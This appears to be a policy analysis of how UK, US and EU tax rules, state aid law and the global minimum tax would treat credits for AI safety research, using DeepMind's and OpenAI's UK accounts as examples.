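US tax law favours research done in the United States, but Britain has its own research credit, so a company with laboratories in London and California has some choice about where to claim. It can move researchers from one country to the other, or it can change an employment contract or an invoice while the same people continue the same work in the same place.

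Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, began in London. Its British company's published accounts show how an American group pays for research abroad.

### The UK credit and its overseas limits

Britain merged two older schemes into one credit for accounting periods starting on or after 1 April 2024. According to the government's guidance, *Research and Development (R&D) tax relief*, the credit is worth 20% of qualifying costs. A company can claim if it trades, is within the charge to UK corporation tax and has a project that meets the official definition of research. The credit counts as taxable income, so at the 25% corporation tax rate the company keeps 15p for each pound of qualifying costs. The UK credit applies to all qualifying spending, whereas the US credit covers only spending above a benchmark. Safety research gets the same rate as any other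 research, and the company doesn't have to publish the results.

HMRC, the UK tax authority, explains the rules on foreign work in *Draft guidance (updated): Research and Development (R&D) tax reliefs* (2024). A company that hires a contractor can generally claim only for work the contractor does in the UK, and if the two are unconnected, only 65% of the payment counts. In HMRC's example, a seed producer pays a contractor to develop AI for grading seeds. Half of the contractor's staff costs are in the UK, so the producer can claim on half of 65%, or 32.5%, of what it pays.

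For workers supplied by another company, the cost counts only if their pay is subject to UK income tax withholding (PAYE) and National Insurance.

No such limit applies to a company's own staff, or to its software, data and cloud computing. A UK company whose researchers rent servers in Norway can therefore include the bill in its claim, although it is unclear whether an American company in the same position could.

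Contractors and supplied workers abroad can still qualify if the company passes all of three tests. The research must need some condition that the UK lacks, the foreign location must have it, and it must be wholly unreasonable for the company to recreate it in the UK. HMRC accepts, for example, a disease that isn't found in Britain, or American banking systems that regulations allow only a team in the United States to access.

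Neither lower costs abroad nor a shortage of workers at home counts as such a condition. HMRC's *Corporate Intangibles Research and Development Manual* confirms that these are the only two exclusions. In one of HMRC's examples, a company advertises for AI scientists in Britain for a long time, gets too few applicants, and takes on several from a foreign university through another employer. It gets no credit for them. In another example, the leading specialists in a rare disease work in Switzerland. Their superior skill does not justify a claim unless it comes with equipment or facilities that the research needs.

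This restriction is serious for AI safety because the best team for a problem may be a handful of people in one city. Some safety work would probably qualify for the exception. HMRC treats volunteers in a drug trial as participants, not workers, so a company might be able to claim for testing a chatbot abroad with speakers of a language that is rare in Britain. It would also have a good case for claiming the cost of a test that uses nuclear secrets American law keeps in American facilities. Hiring foreign experts to break a model's safeguards would not qualify, because the experts would be doing the research themselves.

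### Who claims when one company pays another

When one company commissions research from another, the UK credit is meant to go to the company that decided to do the research, usually the customer. The customer can claim if, when it signed the contract, it intended or contemplated the kind of research the contractor then did. Knowing that some research might be needed isn't enough. HMRC expects the customer to understand the research and specify what it wants. It also considers who owns any patents, carries the financial risk and controls how the work is done.

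If a foreign parent company is outside UK corporation tax and so cannot claim the credit, the UK company doing the work can claim it, even though the parent ordered and paid for the research. Britain therefore subsidises research in London whose results may belong to a company in California.

The same exception applies when the customer is a charity or a government department. A British company that develops tests of dangerous AI abilities for a UK ministry could receive both a fee and a credit for the same work. But the work must count as research for the company that does it. HMRC warns that clinical trials may be routine for a firm that runs them for a living. By the same reasoning, a British evaluator that runs a standard set of safety tests for an American developer might get no credit, while one that invents a new test could claim. The credit does little to fund repeated testing, which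 is also necessary for safety.

HMRC has a rule against two UK companies claiming for the same work. If a British carmaker hires an American engineering firm, and that firm passes the job to its British subsidiary, only the carmaker can claim. The rule does not cover foreign credits, and HMRC notes that the current scheme does not ban claims for research that someone else funds or subsidises.

### What DeepMind's accounts show

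DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 show turnover of £1,325 million, down from £1,527 million in 2023. This turnover consisted of payments from other Alphabet companies for research and development, which include a margin on top of costs. The accounts do not give the agreed margin, but turnover exceeded administrative expenses by about 19% in 2024 and 10% in 2023.

The company formally has no employees and little equipment of its own. Other Alphabet companies employ the people who work for it and charge it for those workers' time. These charges and related costs came to £1,012 million. The company has written off the value of its few computers, and the only equipment left on its balance sheet is £176,000 of furniture and fittings. Google LLC, an American company, has promised it financial support for at least a year.

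Other companies employ the staff, so their cost probably has to pass the payroll test for supplied workers. That test would not apply if DeepMind employed them directly.

DeepMind's accounts show how the company gets paid. They list the UK research credit among the figures that management has to estimate, but do not give the amount.

OpenAI's British company does report the figure. It also does research and charges its parent for it, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). For 2025, it reported research costs of £117.8 million and a credit of £4.7 million, or 4% of those costs. At a rate of 20%, that credit implies only £23.5 million of qualifying costs.

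Pay in shares probably explains much of the gap. The UK credit covers only cash pay, but about two-thirds of the company's £258 million staff bill was share awards. Leading AI companies compete for researchers by offering them shares, so the credit is less generous to these companies than its 20% rate suggests.

### What moves, and what only appears to

#### Staff and computers

The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) describes how Koray Kavukcuoglu moved to California in 2026 and took charge of Google's AI research. The head of a major AI coding project also left Britain for California. Google wanted to catch up with its rivals, and having researchers on two continents had slowed its decisions. The article does not mention tax.

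AI companies are also expanding in London. In November, Alessi (2026) announced in *We're expanding our London home in King's Cross* that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis is staying in the city and that Google plans to buy another building there. OpenAI leased a London office with room for 544 people in April, according to Ingham.

When a researcher moves to California to work for an American company, both the cost and the work leave Britain, which reduces the UK claim. A change of employer can increase the claim without anyone moving. Suppose a British company pays a Californian affiliate for the work of ten researchers. The overseas rule excludes that payment. If the British company instead employs the ten directly in California, the rule no longer applies because they are its own staff.

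Computing costs are even easier to move on paper, because the group can have the cloud provider bill the British company. That is legitimate if the London team uses the computers. If a Californian team uses them for its own project, the British company has paid for someone else's research and should not claim the credit.

#### The contract

In an arrangement like DeepMind's, the parent pays for the research whether or not it succeeds. The group could instead have the British company pay for the work, take the risk and keep the results. If the parent is American, the British company may be able to claim the UK credit under either arrangement. The change would mean the parent no longer has to spread the deduction over 15 years, because the subsidiary would bear the cost and could generally deduct it from its UK profits at once. But the subsidiary needs enough income to use that deduction, and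 a company that only does research may not have it.

#### Ownership of the results

An American parent can own a method that researchers developed in London, even if the researchers stay there. Ownership affects where the group reports its later profits, and groups choose which company owns a patent partly for tax reasons. Karkinsky and Riedel (2012), in *Corporate Taxation and the Choice of Patent Location within Multinational Firms*, found that European multinationals file fewer patents through affiliates in countries with higher tax rates.

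For a safety method, it matters more whether other developers may use it than which Alphabet company owns it.

#### The safety label

The UK credit gives companies no reason to relabel other work as safety research, as a special US credit for safety would.

A group could also swap projects between offices. Suppose it has a safety team in London and an equally expensive product team in San Francisco. If the United States introduced a 25% credit for domestic safety research, the group could move the safety project to San Francisco and the product work to London. It would collect $25 million on $100 million of spending without doing any more safety research. An inspector visiting both offices would find nothing wrong, because the work would have moved. Only a comparison of the group's worldwide safety spending before and after the swap would show that the total had not changed.

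### One project in London or California

In the earlier example, an American company could spend $100 million a year on a safety project in San Francisco or London. With the US credit and an immediate deduction, the San Francisco project costs $73.5 million after tax. In London, the slower deduction raises the cost, but the British company can claim a UK credit of $20 million, of which it keeps $15 million.

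The British company must also earn a profit on the work, as an independent contractor would. If it charges its parent $110 million, it pays $2.5 million of UK tax on the $10 million profit, while the parent's deduction becomes slightly larger. The London project then costs the group about $73 million, so the UK credit almost exactly cancels the advantage that US law gives to San Francisco.

Paying staff partly in shares favours the US credit, which generally counts share awards as wages once they become taxable income for the employee, while the UK credit does not count them. Spending on computing can favour the UK credit, because cloud costs count in the UK but may not count in the United States if the company dominates the use of the servers. The table shows the effect when $30 million of the budget goes on share awards and $40 million on computing.

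| What qualifies for a credit | US credit, San Francisco | UK credit after tax, London | Cost in San Francisco | Cost in London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, in both countries | $5.5 million | $15 million | $73.5 million | $73.0 million |
| Everything except share awards in Britain | $5.5 million | $10.5 million | $73.5 million | $77.5 million |
| As above, and no computing in the United States | $3.3 million | $10.5 million | $75.7 million | $77.5 million |

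These figures use a 7% discount rate for the delayed deductions and exclude California's taxes and credit and any minimum tax. The differences are small enough that rent or salaries could easily outweigh them.

Under existing law, the London project could not earn a credit in both countries, because the US credit excludes foreign research. The 25% safety credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation has no location rule. If Congress adopted it, the parent could claim $25 million in the United States for the research it had paid for, and its British subsidiary could claim $20 million in the UK. The group's cost would fall to about $48 million.

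If the US safety credit covered only domestic work, the project would cost $48.5 million in San Francisco and still cost $73 million in London. Congress could avoid both the double payment and this large gap by extending the credit to foreign work and subtracting any foreign credit. The United States would then pay $5 million for work in London and $25 million for work in San Francisco. The US payment would still favour California, but the company would receive the same combined credit in either city, $25 million before tax.

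The British company might also claim credits in both countries for a Californian team if it employed the researchers through a taxable American branch. However, the US rules exclude research to the extent that someone else funds it, and Britain caps credits according to payroll taxes.

### How strongly companies respond

Economists measure the response to a tax credit as an elasticity, the percentage change in research for each 1% change in its after-tax cost. Wilson's *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (2009) is the best-known study of whether credits create research or merely move it. It compares research spending across US states from 1981 to 2004, when many states introduced or raised credits, and measures how each state's spending responded to its own costs and to costs in neighbouring states.

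When research became 1% cheaper in a state, companies eventually did about 2.5% more of it there, but when it became 1% cheaper in the neighbouring states, research in the state fell by about 2.5%. Nearly all of a state's gain therefore came from other states, and the national total barely changed.

Most of the barriers that matter to moving research are higher between countries than between neighbouring US states. A researcher can move from Nevada to California without a visa and often without changing employer. Wilson's result is therefore more a warning about what could happen between countries than an estimate of what would.

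Knoll and colleagues, in *Cross-Border Effects of R&D Tax Incentives* (2021), found that among multinational groups in Europe, part of the research a country gains from a tax incentive comes from the same groups' affiliates elsewhere. But *International Taxation and the Location of Inventive Activity* (2001), by Hines and Jaffe, suggests that the domestic and foreign research of American multinationals tend to rise and fall together, which supports Ashraf and Cole's argument that foreign research usually adds to research at home. The two findings are compatible because an office in London may help one in California grow while the two compete for a particular project.

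Credits can also raise the total amount of research. *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?* (2002), by Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen, found that in nine rich countries from 1979 to 1997, a 10% fall in the cost of research raised the amount companies did by about 1% at first and by nearly 10% in the long run. These figures are national, so some of the increase may be research that moved from other countries.

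Britain provides better evidence that tax relief leads to new research. In 2008 the government opened its more generous tax scheme for small and medium-sized companies to larger firms. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre et al., 2023) compares firms just below the new size limit with firms just above it. Research rose by about 4% for each 1% fall in its cost, and the firms also patented more. Companies of this size seldom have foreign laboratories to move work from, so most of the increase was probably new research. The study attributes the large response partly to firms that were short of money. That explanation probably does not apply to Alphabet, which plans to invest as much as $205 billion in 2026.

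### Would safety teams follow the money?

Safety teams are small and depend on people with rare skills, so averages across all research may be a poor guide. Biotechnology is a closer comparison. In *State Incentives for Innovation, Star Scientists and Jobs* (2014), Moretti and Wilson found that when tax incentives cut the cost of research in a US state by 10%, the number of leading biotech scientists there rose by 22%. Most of the increase came from scientists who moved in from other states.

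Leading inventors also cross national borders for tax reasons. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2016) found that when the most successful inventors could keep 1% more of their earnings after income tax, the number of them working in a country rose by about 1% among foreigners but only about 0.03% among domestic inventors. The response was larger among inventors at multinationals. However, these inventors were responding to their own tax bills, while a research credit goes to the employer.

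The credit on a highly paid AI researcher's salary may be too small to matter much. According to Ingham's figures, the average salary at OpenAI's British company is about £794,000, and the average total cost, including shares and other benefits, is about £2.3 million. A 20% credit on the salary is worth £119,000 after tax, or roughly 5% of the total cost. For a team of ten, the credit comes to about £1.2 million a year. A company would probably give that up to have the team near the people who train its most powerful models.

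A credit probably influences where a company hires its next team more than where it keeps an existing one. Once a few well-known researchers settle in a city, others may follow, so a small difference in cost could have a larger effect over several years. This is a guess, because none of these studies covers AI safety researchers.

If very few people can do the work, the subsidy may go toward raising their pay. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that higher US government spending on research raised the pay of scientists and engineers, so the usual estimates of how much additional research such spending buys could be 30% to 50% too high. Governments that compete for the same few safety researchers risk raising their pay without getting much more research. Money for training new researchers would ease the shortage more directly than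 a credit paid to employers.

### How governments defend their credits

#### Payroll tests

Britain limits the credit a company can receive in a year to £20,000 plus three times its relevant payroll taxes, unless the company is exempt. A company can carry any excess forward to the next year. The limit works well against claims by companies with no staff. If a group sends a £50 million cloud bill to a British subsidiary with no staff, the subsidiary can receive only £20,000 of a theoretical £10 million credit.

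The cap restricts a company with a large team in Britain much less. Suppose the company has £60 million of qualifying salaries and pays £35 million in payroll taxes. Its cap is about £105 million, and the credit on the salaries uses £12 million of that. It could add £465 million of foreign staff and computing costs before reaching the limit. Those costs would still have to be for its own research, but the cap does not enforce that requirement.

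The payroll test for supplied workers is also lenient. HMRC says that if a worker's pay is even partly subject to UK payroll taxes, all the worker's earnings from the relevant research can count. A company might therefore be able to count all the research earnings of a supplied worker who divides the year between London and California.

#### Transfer-pricing rules

Companies in the same group can choose what they charge one another, so tax authorities apply transfer-pricing rules, which require the prices that independent companies would have agreed. DeepMind's fees include a margin because of these rules. The company's auditors treated the recharging of payroll and administrative costs as a fraud risk, and checked its pricing policy and the calculations behind the charges.

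The rules protect the credit only indirectly. Britain bases the credit on the cost of the research, so a higher fee from the parent raises the subsidiary's taxable profit but not its credit. It would be more of a problem if an affiliate overcharged the subsidiary for staff, because that would raise the subsidiary's costs. A fair price also does not show whether the researchers were working on safety.

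#### Notice before a claim

Companies may have to tell HMRC in advance that they plan to claim. *The Merged R&D Scheme*, a guide from the tax software company GoFile, says this applies to companies that are claiming for the first time or have not claimed in any of the previous three accounting periods. They must give notice within six months of the end of the period, or HMRC will reject the claim. *A new approach for R and D investment*, from the accountancy body ACCA, adds that companies must also send HMRC further information before they submit the claim.

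These requirements help HMRC spot a group that starts claiming through a new British company, but they do little about a company that claims every year and adds foreign costs to its claim. Because the deadline falls after the end of the period, a company can also do all the work before it considers claiming the credit.

A safety credit could require a company to describe its safety projects and planned worldwide spending before the work starts. The tax authority could then compare this description with what the company later claimed. That would make it harder to relabel old work, though officials would need technical help to judge the descriptions.

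#### Taking the money back

HMRC can recover a credit that a company should not have received. But a company that does genuine research in London for two years and then moves the team to California can generally keep the credits for those two years. The UK got the research it subsidised, though it may have wanted the team to stay longer.

Some governments impose stricter terms. Israel's Innovation Authority, which gives research grants to companies, can demand a payment of up to six times the grant when a company transfers the resulting knowledge abroad. For commercial technology, this protects the jobs and profits that the government wanted to keep.

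A rule like Israel's would be a mistake for most safety research, because the country that pays for it benefits when foreign developers use the results. A government would do better to reclaim the money if a company relabelled existing work or broke a promise to publish. It could also require the company to keep the team for a minimum period, but that might deter a company that was unsure how long a project would last.

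## When a credit may not stop at the border: the Fournier ruling and European state aid rules

In 2005 the European Union's highest court ruled in the Fournier case that a member state cannot restrict a research tax credit to research done on its own territory. A member state that subsidised AI safety research through a credit would therefore have to accept work done in the other member states, and would probably also have to satisfy the EU's rules on public support for companies. In 2024, four years after leaving the EU, Britain stopped giving its research credit for most work by contractors abroad, which it could hardly have done as a member.

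### Fournier and the French credit

In the mid-1990s France offered companies a tax credit of 50% on any increase in their research spending over the inflation-adjusted average of the previous two years. Only research carried out in France counted. Laboratoires Fournier, a French drug maker, had hired research centres in several other member states and included their fees in its claims for 1995 and 1996. After an audit in 1998, the tax authority disallowed the fees and billed the company for more tax.

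Because the credit covered only the increase in research spending, excluding a few foreign invoices could cost a company most of it. Suppose a company had spent an average of 20 million francs a year, all in France, and then spent 26 million, of which 4 million went to a laboratory in Belgium. Its credit would have been 3 million francs with the Belgian work included and 1 million without it.

Fournier sued in the administrative court in Dijon, which asked the European Court of Justice in Luxembourg whether European law allowed the French rule. In *Laboratoires Fournier SA v Direction des vérifications nationales et internationales* (2005), the Luxembourg court ruled that it did not. Member states set their own corporate taxes, but they must respect the freedom to provide services, which lets a business in one member state sell its services in another. The French credit made research cheaper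 for customers who used a laboratory in France, which put laboratories elsewhere at a disadvantage.

The French government replied that a country may confine its tax system to its own territory. The Court had accepted that principle in 1997, in a case about how Luxembourg taxed the local branch of a foreign company. It found this case different because France was rewarding companies for buying a service from providers in France.

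The tax authority also argued that the restriction protected the coherence of the tax system. The Court had accepted that argument in 1992, when it let Belgium refuse a deduction for premiums paid to foreign insurers because Belgium gave the deduction in exchange for taxing the eventual payout. In Fournier, the Court found no such direct link between a research credit and corporation tax in general.

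France had two justifications left. One was that the rule promoted research, and the Court agreed that promoting research can justify restricting a freedom. But France was refusing the credit for all research done in other member states, while the Treaty's common research policy aimed to strengthen the scientific base of European industry as a whole. The Treaty also called for removing "legal and fiscal obstacles" to cooperation between companies.

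France's other justification was that tax inspectors must be able to check claims. The European Court of Justice accepted that a state may require companies to establish their research costs clearly and precisely, but the French rule went much further by preventing them from submitting evidence about work done elsewhere. The Court had already rejected a similar restriction, on a tax deduction for drug companies' research, in *Société Baxter, B. Braun Médical SA, Société Fresenius France and Laboratoires Bristol-Myers-Squibb* (1999).

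Supporters of American location rules also argue that domestic work is easier to audit. The Court's answer is a good one in the United States too, since a tax authority can demand proper records and reject a claim that lacks them. But it is easier to accept within the EU, because national tax authorities have a legal duty to help one another with such checks.

### How far the ruling reaches

The judgment deals only with research in other member states. A separate treaty extends the freedom to provide services to Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which form the European Economic Area (EEA) with the EU countries. A laboratory in London or San Francisco has no such protection. It also would not be able to rely on the Court's point about research policy, because that policy was meant to strengthen European industry. A member state may choose to subsidise a safety team in California, but the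 ruling does not require it to.

Fournier had bought its research from outside laboratories. The Baxter case concerned a different freedom, the freedom to set up a business in another member state, so the ban on national location rules probably isn't limited to research bought from contractors.

France has since rewritten its credit, and Article 244 quater B of its General Tax Code now covers research in the EU and in other EEA countries that have agreed to help France fight tax fraud. A private contractor needs approval from the French research ministry. The costs must also count in calculating the company's French taxable profit, so a company in Paris can claim for a contractor in Munich but generally not for what its German subsidiary spends on its own research.

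Germany's Research Allowance Act, in force since 2020, also covers contractors anywhere in the EEA on the same terms as German ones, counting 70% of their fees. For a company's own researchers, it counts only wages subject to German wage tax, which generally excludes staff who live and work abroad. The Fournier judgment does not settle whether a state may exclude employees abroad while covering contractors there.

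### When a credit counts as state aid

A credit that is open to the whole EEA can still break the rules on state aid, the EU's term for public support that favours certain companies. The European Commission's *Framework for State aid for research and development and innovation* (2021), a draft of its guidance on research, states that the Treaty prohibits such aid, with some exceptions. A government must normally notify the Commission of any new aid and wait for approval. If it pays without approval, the Commission can order it to recover the money from the companies with interest. In 2024 the Court of Justice upheld an order for Ireland to recover €13 billion from Apple over Irish tax rulings.

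A tax measure is state aid only if it is selective, that is, if it favours some companies over others in a comparable position. The Court usually asks whether the measure departs from the normal tax rule for some companies but not for others like them. If it does, the government can justify the difference only with a reason that comes from the logic of the tax system, such as avoiding double taxation. A wider policy aim, such as making AI safer, does not count at this stage, but it can help persuade the Commission to approve the aid.

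A credit for all research has a good chance of falling outside the state aid rules. In a 1998 notice on business taxation, since replaced, the Commission said that tax relief for research costs was not aid if it was open to all companies in all industries. But being open to all industries does not guarantee this. Spain once gave tax relief to any company that bought a large enough stake in a foreign firm, and the Court eventually confirmed that the relief was selective, although companies in every industry could use it.

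A credit for AI safety research alone would be much harder to defend, because it would give nothing to a carmaker that develops safer brakes or a drug company that studies side effects, though both also do safety research. A bank or a hospital could claim the credit if it studied AI safety, but that probably wouldn't be enough, since most of the money would go to AI developers. In 2001 the Court ruled that an Austrian rebate on energy taxes was selective because only manufacturers could claim it, even though service companies also used energy. A government planning an AI safety credit should assume that it is state aid.

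Grants to universities are treated differently because state aid rules apply to economic activity, and independent research that a university publishes is generally not economic. According to the Research Council of Norway, which applies the same rules as EU governments because Norway is in the EEA, public funding for a shared research facility may fall outside the state aid rules altogether if companies use no more than 20% of its yearly capacity. A government could therefore pay the full cost of a computing cluster for academic safety researchers and still let companies rent up to a fifth of its capacity. If the cluster served only companies, public funding would usually be limited to 50% of the investment.

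### The ceilings for research aid

Most research aid to companies doesn't need individual approval. The General Block Exemption Regulation lists types of aid that a government can pay without notifying the Commission first, provided that it keeps to the conditions. For research, the main condition is a ceiling on the share of costs that public money may cover. As the Research Council of Norway sets out, the ceiling depends on how close the work is to the market:

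- 100% for fundamental research, which seeks new knowledge with no direct commercial use in view;
- 50% for industrial research, which seeks new knowledge for developing or significantly improving products and services;
- 25% for experimental development, which uses existing knowledge to build and test new or improved products.

The definitions of industrial research and experimental development both mention artificial intelligence by name. (The WTO once had its own ceilings for research subsidies, which also depended on the type of work.)

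The ceilings for industrial research and experimental development rise by 10 percentage points for medium-sized companies and 20 for small ones. They rise by another 15 if the company publishes its results widely, releases them as free or open-source software, or offers licences at a market price and without discrimination to any interested party in the EEA. Certain projects that at least three countries design together can get 25 extra points instead of 15. The total cannot exceed 80%.

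The bonus for publishing suits AI safety well. The American proposal for a 25% credit would make publication a condition of receiving any money, whereas the European rules let a government pay more to a company that shares its results. A credit could have two rates, so that a company unwilling to publish would still do the research at the lower one.

The exemption also limits the size of the aid. A 2023 amendment raised the limits to €55 million per company and project for fundamental research, €35 million for industrial research and €25 million for experimental development. Above those amounts, a government must notify the Commission even if the rate is within the ceiling. The table shows how these rules apply to a 25% credit. Its examples of safety work are illustrative, and officials might classify a particular project differently.

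| Type of research | Possible AI safety project | Normal ceiling | Ceiling for a large company that publishes | Project cost above which a 25% credit needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Studying how neural networks represent goals | 100% | 100% | €220 million |
| Industrial | Finding a new way to train models to resist misuse | 50% | 65% | €140 million |
| Experimental development | Trying out a monitoring tool in realistic conditions | 25% | 40% | €100 million |

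The current regulation expires at the end of December 2026. The European Commission opened an eight-week consultation on a replacement in February and planned to have it in force on 1 January 2027, according to its *Review of the General Block Exemption Regulation*. The replacement was still a draft in late October, when The Guild, a group of research universities, commented on it in *Universities call for smarter State aid rules to strengthen Europe’s innovation capacity* (2026).

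Lexxion's *The Draft New GBER*, by the state aid scholar Phedon Nicolaides, explains that the February draft adds a category of "applied research", which combines industrial research and experimental development so that governments need not separate them. The draft also allows higher rates for small amounts of aid. The new category would help with AI safety, where the same team may invent a method one day and test it on a commercial model the next.

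### Matching a subsidy from outside the Union

A government that wants to exceed the ceilings can ask the Commission for approval, and a foreign subsidy may strengthen its case. Under the matching rule in the Commission's 2022 research framework, the Commission may take into account that competitors outside the Union have received aid of equivalent intensity for similar projects in the past three years, or are going to, when it decides how much aid to allow. The government should supply evidence of the foreign aid if it can, but the Commission may also rely on circumstantial evidence. In the 1990s, an earlier version of the rule let matching aid reach the WTO's ceilings of the time.

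If the United States covered 45% of the cost of developing a safety tool, for example, a member state could ask the Commission to let it match that share for a European competitor, even though the ordinary ceiling is 25%, or 40% if the results are published. The member state would have to show that the projects were similar, and it could not pay until the Commission agreed.

The best-known case of matching involved a battery factory and fell under a separate temporary rule for clean industry. In January 2024 the Commission approved €902 million of German aid for the factory, which the Swedish company Northvolt might otherwise have built in the United States, where it could have received subsidies. Matching helped Germany win the investment, but the American offer did not prove that the business would succeed, and Northvolt went bankrupt in Sweden in March 2025, before the factory opened.

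Matching makes less sense for AI safety research than for batteries, because Europeans can benefit from safety research that the United States pays for. A European government that wants only the results has less reason to fund the same work. The argument for matching depends on keeping researchers and their skills in Europe, and a government should weigh it as an argument about jobs and expertise.

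### A 25% credit for safety research anywhere in the EEA

Suppose a member state offers companies a refundable credit of 25% of the cost of AI safety research done anywhere in the EEA. The credit satisfies the Fournier ruling because a company gets the same credit whether it hires a laboratory in Lisbon or one in the state itself. The state may exclude research done outside the EEA, such as in London or San Francisco.

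The credit is almost certainly selective, so the government needs the block exemption. The rate is within all three ceilings, but it equals the one for experimental development by a large company that keeps its results secret. If such a company also received a grant for 10% of the same costs, the aid would reach 35% and exceed that ceiling. Publishing the results would raise the ceiling to 40% and make the combination lawful.

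The *Annex to the information request*, a document from a state aid case, quotes the exemption's own rules about borders. A government cannot use the exemption for aid that obliges companies to buy national goods or services, or that restricts them from exploiting their results in other member states. The government may require a company to have a local branch when it receives the money. The rule on exploiting results suits most safety research, but a government that wanted to keep dangerous test results within its own borders might need the Commission's approval.

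Governments normally have to show that aid changes what a company does, so the company must apply before it starts the project. Under the draft regulation, as Lexxion explains, officials would instead presume that automatic tax credits with objective criteria have this effect. This would save paperwork but would not prevent relabelling, so a government might still want companies to describe their projects in advance.

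The European rules cover computing fairly generously. Eligible costs include staff, contract research, other operating expenses and the depreciation of equipment while the project uses it. A developer that owns its chips could therefore count part of their cost, which the American research credit does not allow, and rented computing should qualify as an operating expense. Repeating standard safety tests on an existing product probably would not qualify, because the definition of experimental development excludes routine changes.

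Large projects, such as those of the largest AI developers, would have to wait for the European Commission's approval. At a rate of 25%, a €300 million programme of mainly industrial research would earn a credit of €75 million, more than twice the €35 million notification threshold. The government could avoid notification by capping the credit at the threshold, but that would cut the programme's effective rate to less than 12%.

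Under the current regulation, a scheme that costs more than €150 million a year keeps its exemption beyond the first six months only if the Commission approves a plan to evaluate its effects. A 25% credit would reach that threshold once companies claimed for €600 million of research a year. The draft regulation drops the evaluation requirement, which would be unfortunate for a safety credit because nobody yet knows how much new research one would produce.

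The hurdle that a government is most likely to overlook is the exemption's exclusion of any "undertaking in difficulty", a category that includes many companies whose accumulated losses have used up more than half of the capital their shareholders paid in. A four-year-old AI developer that had raised €400 million and lost €250 million would be excluded if it had no other reserves, even with €150 million left to spend. Yet the credit is refundable so that loss-making companies can use it. This loss test does not apply to small and medium-sized companies less than three years old, and the draft would let certain other start-ups receive research aid. The Guild supports that change. Until it takes effect, the credit would favour profitable companies and those that had raised money recently.

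The government could therefore start paying most small and medium-sized claims immediately. It would need approval for the largest projects and for rates above the ceilings. Under the current rules, it would also need approval for its evaluation plan if the scheme grew large. The Commission would also learn who received awards above €100,000, because the draft requires governments to publish them. DeepMind's accounts disclose less than that about its British credit.

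### Why the ban holds, and who pays

Few governments would give up a location rule on their own, because they would be paying for work abroad while their neighbours kept their own money at home. EU members accepted a general ban on restricting services from one another, and the Court applied it to research credits. In return, each country's laboratories gained access to the others' credits. A French company could enforce the ban by suing its own tax authority, so no other government had to start a dispute with France. But the judgment came about ten years after Fournier did the research.

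American states have made no such bargain, and their credits generally cover only research within the state. Wilson found that these credits mostly moved research from one state to another. Extending them to research done elsewhere would remove the incentive to move, at least for companies that could claim their home state's credit for work in another state.

The obvious objection is that each treasury then pays for work done in other countries. Suppose a 25% credit costs a country €25 million and leads to €100 million of safety research that would not have happened otherwise. The country values the jobs and skills at €20 million if all the work is done at home, and its share of the extra protection at €8 million wherever the work is done. With a location rule, it gets €28 million in benefits for €25 million. If it opens the credit to work done abroad and 40% of the work moves to a neighbour,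 the jobs and skills at home are worth only €12 million. The total benefit falls to €20 million, below the credit's cost, and the country would do better to abolish the credit.

A neighbour with the same credit funds work in the country, which brings the country another €8 million in jobs and skills. The country receives that benefit whether or not it offers a credit itself. Both countries are better off if both keep their credits, but each can save money by dropping its own and still benefiting from the other's. The Court can forbid a location rule, but it cannot make a government offer a credit.

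How serious this is depends on how much of the research moves abroad. In the example, the credit still pays for itself if up to 15% does. It also pays for itself at 40% if access to better teams raises the country's share of the protection from €8 million to €13 million.

France kept its credit after the ruling and in 2008 made it far more generous. It replaced a formula partly based on increases in spending with a credit of 30% on all qualifying research spending up to €100 million a year and 5% above that. This is only one country's decision, but it suggests that the French government did not expect most of the money to go abroad. A government that does expect most of the money to go abroad can spend more through grants, where officials choose the projects and national agencies still mostly fund institutions at home. It can also pay into a joint European research budget, where countries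 share the cost before anyone decides where the work will be done.

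## The global minimum tax: when another country can tax back a credit

A state can also lose part of a research subsidy to another government. If tax credits bring a large multinational's tax in one country below 15% of its profit there, another country may be entitled to collect the difference. The risk depends mainly on whether the credit is payable in cash.

### How the tax works

More than 135 countries backed the minimum tax in 2021 through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that coordinates tax rules. The tax, officially called Pillar Two, applies to multinationals with revenue above €750 million, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*.

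The model rules in the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from Digitalisation of the Economy* (2021) require a multinational group to calculate its tax rate separately for each country, so it cannot average a low rate in one country with a high rate in another. The rate is the group's taxes in the country divided by its profit there, after adjustments to both figures. If the rate is below 15%, the group owes a top-up tax on the profit that remains after subtracting an allowance based on local payroll and tangible assets such as buildings and machines.

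The country where the profit arises can collect the top-up first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it has no such tax, the parent company's country can collect under the "income inclusion rule". If that country doesn't collect either, other countries where the group operates can do so under the "undertaxed profits rule". Britain has adopted all three.

### Why the form of a credit matters

Suppose a company earns £1,000 million in one country, owes £250 million in tax and receives £120 million in credits. If the credits count as a reduction in tax, the company has paid £130 million, or 13% of its profit, and owes a top-up of £20 million. If they count as income, it has paid £250 million on a profit of £1,120 million, or 22.3%, and owes no top-up. The example ignores the allowance for payroll and assets, which would make the top-up somewhat smaller.

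Before any top-up tax, the credit is worth £120 million to the company whether it counts as a tax reduction or as income. But a credit that counts as a tax reduction triggers a top-up once it exceeds £100 million, while one that counts as income does so only above about £667 million.

If the country has a domestic top-up tax, it takes back £20 million of its own subsidy. Otherwise the parent company's government can collect the money, even though it did not pay for the research.

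A credit counts as income if it is a "qualified refundable tax credit", which the state must pay in cash or a cash equivalent within four years of the company meeting the conditions. The UK research credit is generally treated this way. Some credits that companies can sell to one another also count as income, so both of Haykel's suggestions for helping loss-making developers, cash payment and sale, could qualify. Baker McKenzie's *Pillar Two Side-by-Side Package Released* (2026) points out that the existing US research credit does not meet the test for refundable credits.

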